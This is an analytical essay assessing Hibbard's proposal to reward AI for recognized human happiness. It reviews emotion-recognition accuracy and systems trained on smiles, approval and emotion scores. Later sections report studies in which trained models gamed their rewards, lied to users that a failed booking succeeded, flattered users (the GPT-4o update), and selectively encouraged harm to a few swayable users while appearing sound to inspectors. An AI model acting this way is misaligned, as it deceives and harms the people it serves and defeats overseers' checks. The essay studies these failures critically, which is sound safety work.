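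Hibbard was right that the smiley faces no longer matter to the decision whether to build the 2001 machine, since it would fail even without them. They still matter to later designs that depend on what a machine has learned about people, including his own replacement for the 2001 design. If the first agent's model of a woman is wrong, the second agent will consult that faulty model and act on its answers. Hibbard acknowledged in 2014 that errors in an agent's model can cause serious failures, and gave the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head.

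## How well machines read happiness, 2001 to 2026

Every version of Hibbard's design needs a machine that can tell how people are doing. In the 2002 paper, Hibbard expected "relatively simple machines" to learn this easily from faces, voices and body language. None of the paper's seven references is a study of machines that do this.

A machine rewarded for human happiness has to recognize an expression, such as a smile, from pixels and sound, and then infer the feeling behind it. If the target is life satisfaction, as Hibbard wanted from 2005 on, it also has to judge from those feelings whether the person's life is going well. Machines now recognize expressions about as well as people do, at least on some tests. Both machines and human onlookers are much worse at inferring feelings, and the work described below barely addresses life satisfaction.

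### Obedient faces

Two months before Hibbard's column appeared, Pantic and Rothkrantz's *Automatic Analysis of Facial Expressions* surveyed the existing programs. Most of these sorted faces into some or all of six emotions: happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and disgust. Their developers reported accuracies from about 85% to 100%, similar to or better than the roughly 87% of such faces that a trained human observer gets right.

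The tests were easy, though. Developers tested the program with the perfect score on the same 94 pictures they had used to train it. Another program, trained on 193 pictures of nine Japanese women, got 92% right on held-back pictures of the same women, but 75% on pictures of women not in its training set. Two others, tested on people not in their training sets, got 85% and 86% right, using pictures of 15 and 12 people respectively. Most developers assumed a face without a beard or glasses, looking straight into the camera under constant light. One program sometimes mistook lip-biting for a smile. Pantic and Rothkrantz declined to rank the programs because there was no common set of test pictures.

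Kanade, Cohn and Tian presented a database of facial expressions in *Comprehensive Database for Facial Expression Analysis* in 2000. They had filmed 210 adults, 81% of them white Americans, and digitized 2,105 short sequences from 182 of them. The version other researchers could download had about 500 sequences from 100 people, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database*.

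An experimenter told each person to perform 23 facial displays, such as raising the corners of the mouth. Trained coders then recorded which facial movements they saw, using a catalogue of 44 that psychologists had developed. The codes didn't record whether the person was happy, so a program trained on them learned only which parts of the face had moved.

Kanade and colleagues knew that faces in daily life differ from faces in the laboratory. Separate nerve pathways control deliberate and spontaneous movements, and the deliberate ones are often less symmetrical and timed differently. Many people can spontaneously raise just the outer part of their eyebrows, but few can do it on request. In the laboratory each display began and ended with a neutral face, whereas ordinary expressions run into one another. People also typically smile while turning toward somebody, which turns their face away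 from a fixed camera.

Picard, Vyzas and Healey measured the body instead. In *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence*, one person tried to feel each of eight emotional states every day for several weeks, while four sensors recorded muscle tension, sweating, pulse and breathing. Their program identified the right state 81% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. Two years later Picard (2003), in *Affective computing*, warned that it would be wrong to conclude that computers can recognize people's emotions with 80% accuracy. She compared the result to early speech recognition, when a program could tell which of eight digits a person had spoken.

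In 2001, Hibbard could have cited good evidence that machines would learn to recognize a clear, posed smile, but almost none about the unposed expressions of everyday life.

### Better than a second expert

The strongest evidence for Hibbard's forecast comes from Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. They showed 2,500 computer-generated portraits to eleven models that take both pictures and text. Four psychology experts had rated every portrait for 40 emotions, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7.

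The team that built this test had concluded that such models did no better on average than random guessing. But the standard prompt required exactly 25 emotions for each face, so a model that detected three had to make up 22. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a prompt without that requirement, its agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.00 to 0.43. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large differences more than small ones.

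Hallmen and colleagues asked each model one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability it assigned to "yes". On the five emotions the experts agreed about most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. Agreement between a model and an individual expert averaged 0.553 across the eleven models and was above 0.468 for every model.

A machine can agree with the experts better than they agree with each other, probably because every expert has quirks and a model that is close to the common view avoids most of them. The average of three experts agrees with the fourth at 0.563, and only one model did better.

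This result came from artificial faces. On real photographs of posed expressions, the new way of asking helped only a little, and not with every model. Across all 40 emotions, agreement among the experts was only 0.20, so their judgments are a weak standard for the models.

Machines do worse on other tests. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) covers several collections of face pictures, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash got more than 60% right and OpenAI's GPT-5 got less than 25%. Most of GPT-5's errors came from blurry pictures in which it couldn't make out enough detail. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered about 70% of the questions about the emotion expressed in a single video clip, but the best model got only 55% right when the question was about a pair of clips. Newer models would probably do better.

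Reading happiness is difficult partly because people disagree about what they see. For *Chehre*, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked 203 students to act out 40 emojis on video, transferred their movements to synthetic faces and showed the results to 1,242 other students, about 30 for each clip. The viewers chose the label that fitted best. Their agreement was 0.305 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, although nearly all were young people at one university. Azari and colleagues also shifted a model's answers by giving it a personality. For one clip, a model told to be unfriendly and dominant dropped "amazed" and "excited" and kept only "surprised". Anyone who used such a model to score happiness would have to control its instructions as carefully as its training.

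It is often unclear whether a test of emotion recognition in speech measures a model's grasp of the tone or of the words. A model that gets "I'm so happy for you" right may have used only the words. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) points out that collections of recordings differ in how much the words alone reveal the emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this. A sarcastic "that's just great" would help distinguish the two abilities, because its words and tone convey different emotions.

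I think Hibbard was basically right about expressions. The models that beat a second expert have between 1.3 and 14 billion adjustable settings. Nobody in 2001 would have called them simple, but they are simple compared with the superintelligence he had in mind. He also didn't expect superintelligence soon, so recognizers had plenty of time to improve.

### Smiling at a broken web form

A program that detects every smile must still determine why the person is smiling. Hoque, McDuff and Picard studied this problem in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (2012) by making people frustrated with a computer.

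The researchers told 27 graduate students that they were evaluating a web form. The form claimed that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished it in under two minutes, a number the researchers had invented, and a large timer ran in the middle of the screen. The form rejected the date without explaining the format, then demanded at least 500 characters of self-description with copying and pasting disabled. Finally it presented nearly illegible verification puzzles and refused every answer. The students had to explain to the camera why they had failed. Afterwards they watched a popular video of a laughing baby and were asked to tell a funny story of their own, but two were still so frustrated that they didn't want to.

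Close to 90% of the students smiled while frustrated, although they were alone in the room and later reported significant frustration. In a separate experiment, the researchers had asked 15 employees of a large company to recall a frustrating experience and show their frustration. Close to 90% of them did not smile. People apparently don't know that they smile when things go wrong, so they don't smile when they act frustrated.

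The difference between acted and real expressions matters for training data. The best of five programs sorted the acted clips into frustration, delight and neutral with 88% accuracy. On the real clips, the best program was 48% accurate, compared with 38% for always guessing "neutral".

Hoque and colleagues then tried to tell the two kinds of smile apart, using 34 silent clips, 14 of delighted smiles and 20 of frustrated ones. Ten people watched the clips and recognized 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. The best program, which used the way a smile's strength changes from second to second, was 92% accurate.

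So the information may be there even when people miss it, but I would not put much weight on the 92%. The delighted smiles lasted 13.8 seconds on average and the frustrated ones 7.5, and the program received each clip padded with zeros to a fixed length. It could therefore have used a clip's length as a clue, much as the Army's network in the tank story used the weather. A similar program that received only averages over each clip, without the length, got 85%. The researchers also tested on one clip at a time and trained on the rest, which could include other clips of the same student.

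### Finding the smile and finding the happy person

Suppose a camera in a canteen takes 1,000 pictures of people's faces. In 300 of them the person is happy. Happy people are smiling in 60% of their pictures, and everybody else is smiling in 20% of theirs, out of politeness, embarrassment or frustration. A detector finds 95% of the smiles and also reports a smile on 5% of the faces that have none. (All of these numbers are made up.)

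| | Happy | Not happy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Actual smiles | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Smiles the detector reports | 177 | 161 | 338 |

Only 177 of the 338 reports, or 52%, come from a happy person. The same answer follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the detector's hit rates with the share of happy people. The detector reports a smile for 59% of the happy people (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) and for 23% of the others (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), so

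$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.59 \times 0.3}{0.59 \times 0.3 + 0.23 \times 0.7} \approx 0.52.$$

A perfect smile detector would raise this to 180 out of 320, or 56%. The remaining errors aren't about smiles at all.

Distinguishing between kinds of smile helps more. If someone judged the 320 actual smiles and recognized delight as well as Hoque's ten viewers did, they would accept about 151 of the 180 happy smiles and about 64 of the other 140. Then 70% of the accepted smiles would come from happy people.

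The result also depends on how many people are happy to begin with. Suppose the same camera now watches a line at a tax office instead of the canteen, and only 50 of the 1,000 pictures show a happy person. The detector works as before and reports 248 smiles, but only about 30 of them, or 12%, come from happy people. The number of happy people has fallen by 83% and the number of reported smiles by only 27%, so a reward based on those reports would greatly understate the drop in happiness.

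### How much a face says about a feeling

Psychologists would need to measure the real rates to replace the made-up figures of 60% and 20%. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed what psychologists had found, drawing on more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The review examined how often people make the expected face when they feel the emotion, how rarely they make it when they don't, and whether the answers hold across cultures.

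They concluded that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for anyone to infer a person's emotional state from the face. Most studies don't report how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion, so the figure to compare with the 20% is largely unknown. In two field studies of judo, only 8 of 55 winning fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced the kind of smile, with raised cheeks and wrinkles at the eyes, that many researchers regard as the sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

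Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of many such studies. On average, the full expected expression accompanied the emotion in 13% of cases, or 23% when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of the emotion people reported and the strength of the expression was .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their expected faces.

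*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology.

Both can be right, because an effect that counts as large in social psychology can still be too weak to measure feelings reliably. If expression and feeling both follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of .30 means that, of two people chosen at random, the one with the stronger expression also has the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link is real and worth studying, but a machine that used expressions to decide whom to help would often pick the wrong person.

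The reply also criticizes Durán and Fernández-Dols for leaving studies that compare each person with themselves out of their main analyses. This point favors Hibbard, because his machine would know everyone for years and could compare a man's face today with his own face last month instead of with a stranger's. Hoque and colleagues found some support for this, because a few of their students smiled much more strongly when delighted than when frustrated, although the difference disappeared in the average over all the students.

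Culture also makes happiness harder to read. In studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, students in Canada, Gabon, China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed the faces they believed they make. Their poses for anger, fear and surprise had much in common across countries, but the evidence for a shared happy pose was weaker, even though the smile is often considered universal. The psychologists Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found in 2002 that people read faces from their own cultural group more accurately, so a machine trained on labelled faces probably inherits its labellers' habits. Researchers also found that actors portray the same emotion with many different faces, according to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*.

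Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers banned them because expressions vary between cultures, situations and individuals, and because employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor.

### What the speaker felt

Most collections of faces and voices contain emotion labels from onlookers. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether programs that learn from such labels can predict how speakers rate their own feelings. They trained the programs on podcast recordings and tested them on 273 spoken monologues averaging about two minutes. After each monologue, the speaker rated how pleasant and how excited they felt.

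The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For excitement, the programs scored around 0, although one of them scored 0.48 when predicting onlookers' ratings of the same recordings. For pleasantness, the best programs scored about 0.35.

Human onlookers did no better than the programs. Their ratings agreed with the speakers' own at 0.35 for pleasantness and slightly below 0 for excitement. The programs had already learned what they could from labels given by people who didn't know how the speakers felt, so more labels of the same kind would not help.

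The score depended heavily on the topic. An open language model working from the transcript reached 0.8 for pleasantness when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally, but nearly zero when the content mattered little to them. The same model had judged how much each topic mattered, and El-Tawil and colleagues checked only a tenth of those judgments for obvious errors, so the contrast needs confirmation. If the contrast holds, it is encouraging for a machine like Hibbard's, which would talk with people about their children and their illnesses, though it would still learn very little from small talk.

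How well Hibbard's assumption has held here depends on the standard. In 2006 he asked for a machine that recognizes emotions as accurately as any human does, and on the monologues machines are already about as good as the human onlookers. But the person who has the feeling knows it better than an onlooker does, and neither machines nor onlookers do well when that person is the standard.

### From two minutes to a life

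The filmed sequences of 2000 lasted two seconds at most. The smiles in Hoque's study lasted around ten seconds, and the monologues two minutes. The researchers did not ask participants in any of these studies how their lives were going.

Watching a person for longer reduces a machine's random errors but not its consistent ones. Suppose a machine scores a woman's happiness from her face every day, and each score is off by 3 points in a random direction. The average of 100 daily scores is then typically off by only 0.3. But suppose she also smiles at everyone from habit, which adds 2 points every day, while her equally happy brother has a stern face, which lowers his score by 1. After 100 days, or 10,000, her average will still be about 3 points higher than his. The machine could remove the difference only by finding out from some other source how the two of them feel.

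Even perfect knowledge of feelings would not be enough. Like the tired trainee surgeon who would choose her career again, a man who nurses his dying father for a year may be sad on most days and still consider it one of the best things he has done, but his face doesn't show what he cares about. The same problem may appear in the portraits with 40 emotions, where experts agreed most about elation, while contentment, which is closer to life satisfaction, was not among the top five.

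The obvious alternative is to ask people how they feel, and Picard suggested in 2003 that a computer could supplement its imperfect sensing by occasionally inquiring, "hey, how's it going?" Psychologists already measure life satisfaction mainly through questionnaires, and language models have made it cheap to ask people and follow up on their answers. People sometimes answer politely or mistakenly too, but they can be asked about the past ten years, which their faces don't show.

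Researchers could test Hibbard's assumption directly by recording volunteers for several years, periodically asking how satisfied they are with their lives, and checking whether a program can predict their answers from their faces and voices alone. The most informative volunteers would be people like the man with the dying father, whose daily mood is the opposite of how they judge their lives.

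## Systems trained on smiles, voices and approval, 2007 to 2026

Hibbard's second technical assumption was that a machine rewarded for the happiness it recognizes will treat people well. Nobody can test this yet on a superintelligent machine, but researchers and companies have trained much smaller systems on smiles, cheerful replies, emotion scores and thumbs-up clicks. Most of these systems learned to get more of whichever signal they were trained on. That benefited people when the easiest way to do it was to be useful to them, which was not always true.

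### Learning a task from a face

In an experiment Broekens reported in 2007, a person watched a simulated robot learn a simple task. A program used a fixed rule to turn the person's facial expressions into extra reward or punishment for the robot. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the robot learned significantly faster than one without this social reward.

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had a program learn for itself what a user's facial expressions meant. In a simulated task inspired by artificial hands, the program chose a grip for an object and then moved forward to grasp it. A user who disliked the grip pushed a button, which gave the program a penalty of 5 and sent it back to the start. The program observed only 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and it learned which expressions tended to come before a push.

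In the hardest test, all 15 objects were new to the program. It needed 137.4 button pushes on average, compared with 623.6 for a program that couldn't see the user's face. It had learned to try one grip after another until the user's expression signaled it to go ahead.

The comparison somewhat favors the program that used facial expressions, because the other program identified each object only by a number and couldn't apply what it had learned to new objects. Even so, the other program did better in the simplest tests, which had two grips. There was also only one user, who had practiced and been told to make clear, repeatable expressions. The reward came from the button, so if the user had smiled before every push, the program would have learned to avoid smiles.

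In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to estimate from a viewer's face which reward a simulated taxi had just received. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen volunteers, who didn't know they were teaching anything, watched the taxi, and their pay depended on its points.

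They then gave the network to a taxi program that had no information about which objects were good, and ten new people watched it drive. The program used their reactions to infer the ranking of the three kinds of object. It did better than random driving in 9 of the 10 sessions, and in 7 it finally favored a ranking that leads to the best possible driving. With some adaptation, the network also ranked eight recordings of a robot sorting cans, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one.

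Faces were weak evidence even here. Six of the researchers tried to infer the rankings themselves from recordings of the viewers, and only one did clearly better than chance. But weak evidence adds up. Suppose people smile after 40% of good events and 20% of bad ones, and the taxi starts with even odds on whether passengers are good. If it picks up five passengers and sees three smiles, the odds become

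$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^3 \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^2 = 4.5 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 82% in favor of passengers.

The taxi program uses viewers' faces to work out what they want it to collect, then tries to collect it. Making them laugh at something else might mislead the program, but it would earn no points. Hibbard's 2001 design, by contrast, rewards the smile itself. The taxi program is therefore closer to his 2012 design, in which a machine first learns what people value and then acts on it.

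Cui and colleagues warned that people who know a machine is reading their reactions may fake them to steer it. They also warned that others could use the method without people's consent to make advertisements and political messages more persuasive.

### When the reaction is the goal

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) trained a drawing program to please its viewers. The program, Sketch RNN, turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing of, say, a cat. Webcams recorded the reactions of 28 people to 334 drawings. A second program learned to predict these reactions from the numbers, and a third learned to change the numbers to increase predicted amusement and contentment and reduce predicted sadness and concentration. The researchers chose these expressions because a small pilot study had linked them to how much people liked a drawing.

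The tuning worked fairly well. New viewers preferred the tuned program's drawings to the original's in 62% of choices (2,843 to 1,770), and they looked more amused and less sad. The tuned program had apparently learned that people smile at cats with big, smiling faces. So a system trained on human smiles began to produce smiling faces, though a drawn smile increased its reward only if it improved a viewer's expression.

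Facial expressions were a noisy measure of a drawing's quality. People smiled at the idea of a computer that draws, and at their own faces on the screen. One viewer beamed at a drawing no better than a scribble. People also looked sadder as they saw more sketches, so a drawing's score could depend on when it appeared.

Jaques and colleagues thought their approach could make AI safer. They wrote that an agent motivated by the satisfaction people express "will be less likely to take actions against human interest". This is essentially Hibbard's argument, although they didn't cite him. Their experiment couldn't test this claim because their program could only draw cats, crabs and rhinoceroses, which gave it few ways to harm people's interests.

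In the next experiment, a system learned to exploit its reward. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots (*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, 2019). A chatbot earned reward when the user's words became more positive, when the conversation lasted longer, and when the user laughed, which the researchers measured by counting each "ha". It also earned some reward for asking questions, whether or not they pleased the user.

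A chatbot that only maximized this reward asked a question in every turn and made every reply as long as the program allowed. Much of what it wrote was nonsense, such as "where did you say to me?" Other versions were penalized for straying from the language of the chatbot they started from. They wrote polite, cheerful sentences, and people rated them about 14 out of 35, compared with about 12 for the version without the penalty.

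The penalized chatbots got more positive reactions from people than the original chatbot did, but people didn't rate the quality of their conversation any higher. Jaques and colleagues thought the rewards they used didn't fully cover what makes a conversation good. Users' emotions were still a better guide than their explicit votes, since a chatbot trained only on positive and negative sentiment scored 15.4 out of 35, while one trained only on upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0. The margins of error overlap, but a real difference is plausible because people rarely voted. This supports Hibbard's choice of expressions over buttons.

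### Why pushing harder makes things worse

Companies that make language models show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts these choices, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has the same role as Hibbard's recognizer, though these companies rarely use faces.

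As training raises the reward model's score, the true quality of the replies typically improves at first and then gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called reward over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people about every reply would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized replies against the smaller models.

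The simplest way to do this is to generate n replies and keep the one with the highest score. Let d measure how far this moves the system from its original behavior. (It is the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence.) Gao and colleagues found that the true quality R follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into it. For reinforcement learning, β log d replaces βd. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

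| Replies to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The winning reply's score on the reward model rises throughout the table. But the reply chosen from 22,000 is barely better than the one chosen from 6, and the one chosen from 24 million is no better than the first reply. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula from values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

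Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. The reply with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. If half the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality and half from bell-shaped random error, then on average half of each extra point is real, so quality rises more slowly than the scores but doesn't fall. A fall needs another cause, such as rare replies that the reward model scores far too high. A longer search is more likely to find them.

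A machine that randomly misjudges people's moods would likewise only waste some of its effort. The danger comes from anything whose happiness it greatly overestimates, such as Yudkowsky's mannequins.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data raise the true quality a system can reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one but didn't over-optimize more. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that intelligence alone may not make over-optimization worse, although they compared only two model sizes.

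Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same decline for these methods and describes it with nearly the same formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can push a system for a given amount of data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

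$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the system may move from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. If K is much larger than log M, the extra freedom brings no further gain and makes over-optimization more likely.

More data increases the gain very slowly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so developers with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Hibbard set no limit on how far his machine could move from familiar behavior, and such a limit is the main protection this research recommends.

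The judge in these experiments was a fixed program, so nothing the language model wrote could change its standards. But a system that talks to the people who reward it can also try to influence them.

### A friend who wants you to feel better

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, built a system quite close to Hibbard's design, but with simulated people. One language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a problem and, after every reply, updates a score from 0 to 100 for how that person feels. The model in training gets the final score, divided by 100, as its reward. It is instructed to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Conversations last at most ten turns.

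The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 invented situations. Its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated person feeling terrible (a score below 10) fell from 76% to 9%. The model also improved at everyday chat, from 37.8 to 62.1, and its mathematical ability declined only slightly.

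During training the model learned to praise people more and show more empathy, but it still rarely gave advice or analysed the problem. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Some evidence supports this, since the little advice the model gave made the simulated people feel worse at first but better later. But a man who is six months behind with his rent needs to call his landlord, even if he also needs sympathy. The reward doesn't depend on whether he calls, because it covers only the conversation.

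It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real people. DeepSeek-V3 played the users both in training and in the main test, so the trained model may partly have learned which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Wang and colleagues checked that the model wasn't raising its score just by writing longer replies, but this check doesn't rule out flattery, which can be brief. They also point out that the emotion score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire. That is good evidence that the score is meaningful in ordinary conversations, but Gao's curve shows that a score can become a worse guide once a system trains to increase it.

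Wang and colleagues also tried simulated users who were harder to please and said less about their feelings. A model trained on these users scored only 66.4 on the ordinary test. When tested with similarly reserved users, it scored 44.7, while the model trained on more open users scored 59.6. A machine of Hibbard's kind would probably learn little from people who hide their feelings, but it might serve them reasonably well using what it had learned from others.

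### Two users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for harmful behavior that user approval can reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and simulated users who rated it good or bad. They then trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

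The model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it played a chatbot therapist and learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they gave it good ratings when it did.

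Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some of the users easy to sway. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their character descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Selective harm can get a model more approval than always giving good advice. Suppose 2 of 100 users are swayable and approve only when the model encourages harm, while the other 98 approve only of good advice. A model that always gives good advice gets 98 approvals, one that always encourages harm gets 2, and one that can tell the two groups apart gets all 100. An inspector who reads 50 random conversations with this third model has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong, because $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$.

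Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, this improved the model's scores on the standard tests but didn't make its behavior much less harmful. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of traveling, for example by mentioning bad weather.

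When the researchers had the trained therapist model write out its reasoning, that reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice on the grounds of the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not show what determines a model's answer. Still, it is a warning for Hibbard's plan to put inspectors inside the design teams, because an inspector who read it would find expressions of concern for people.

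No real people took part in the study, and the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. They admit that one of their settings, in which people who try something harmful have a good experience, is unrealistic. But they point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which language models learned to mislead human evaluators about whether an answer was correct. Their main result requires only that a few users reward something that is bad for them.

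### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call such flattery and agreement sycophancy. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

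In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. It trains its models with several rewards, including ones for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

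OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

In that trial, OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to collect approval was therefore likely to do well.

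The flattery also went against OpenAI's written rules for its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

It is less clear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were to blame, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on people's preferences increases flattery when flattering replies are more common among the highest-scoring replies than among all the model's replies. For example, suppose 30 of a model's 100 possible replies flatter the user, but 5 of the 10 highest-scoring replies do. Training the model to write replies like those 10 would raise the share of flattering replies from 30% to 50%.

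*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests this explanation on three families of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Flattery arose mainly in the earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate selected answers. The two findings are compatible, since a model has to produce some flattering replies before a reward can favor them. But because flattery can arise in these earlier stages, a flattering machine does not by itself prove that rewarding approval has failed. The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence because the behavior changed noticeably with one update that included a new reward for approval.

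*Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimize language models for people's well-being instead of their short-term approval. Hibbard made much the same change in 2005, when he replaced immediate pleasure with life satisfaction. Optimizing for well-being would probably help, but someone would still have to measure it, and a system could over-optimize that measure too.

### How Hibbard's machine would differ

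Hibbard could fairly object that these systems were optimized for the short term, whereas his machine would plan years ahead. The drawing program was optimized for a single reaction, and the conversations in the study by Williams and colleagues lasted one or two exchanges.

A machine that also took into account the traveler's expression at the airport two weeks later would have a reason to tell her the truth about the failed booking, just as it would have a reason to avoid a drug that wears off.

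Foresight doesn't keep a machine from telling a falsehood that never makes anyone unhappy later. A retired man who writes bad poems may enjoy false praise for the rest of his life, so planning thirty years ahead would not lead a machine to stop praising him. A longer horizon also gives a machine time to make people easier to please. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length. They expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

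Hibbard might also object that thumb ratings are a poor substitute for facial expressions, because people rarely click and their faces can show disappointment they don't bother to report. But the traveler who mistakenly believes she has a ticket will smile as sincerely as she clicks, because neither signal can reflect a fact she doesn't know.

These systems differ most from the superintelligent machines Hibbard had in mind in how little power they had. They could choose a grip, steer a simulated taxi, draw or write, but none could operate on a brain or build a mannequin, and their developers could replace them at any time. The experiments therefore can't show what a machine would do if it could resist correction.

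These systems show that a machine can go wrong without much power. In 2003 Yudkowsky expected a machine with Hibbard's reward to behave well until it was strong enough to win. GPT-4o's flattery appeared while the model was weak, and OpenAI noticed it within days because it affected so many conversations. The model that singled out 2% of its users was no stronger, but its behavior would have been much harder to notice.
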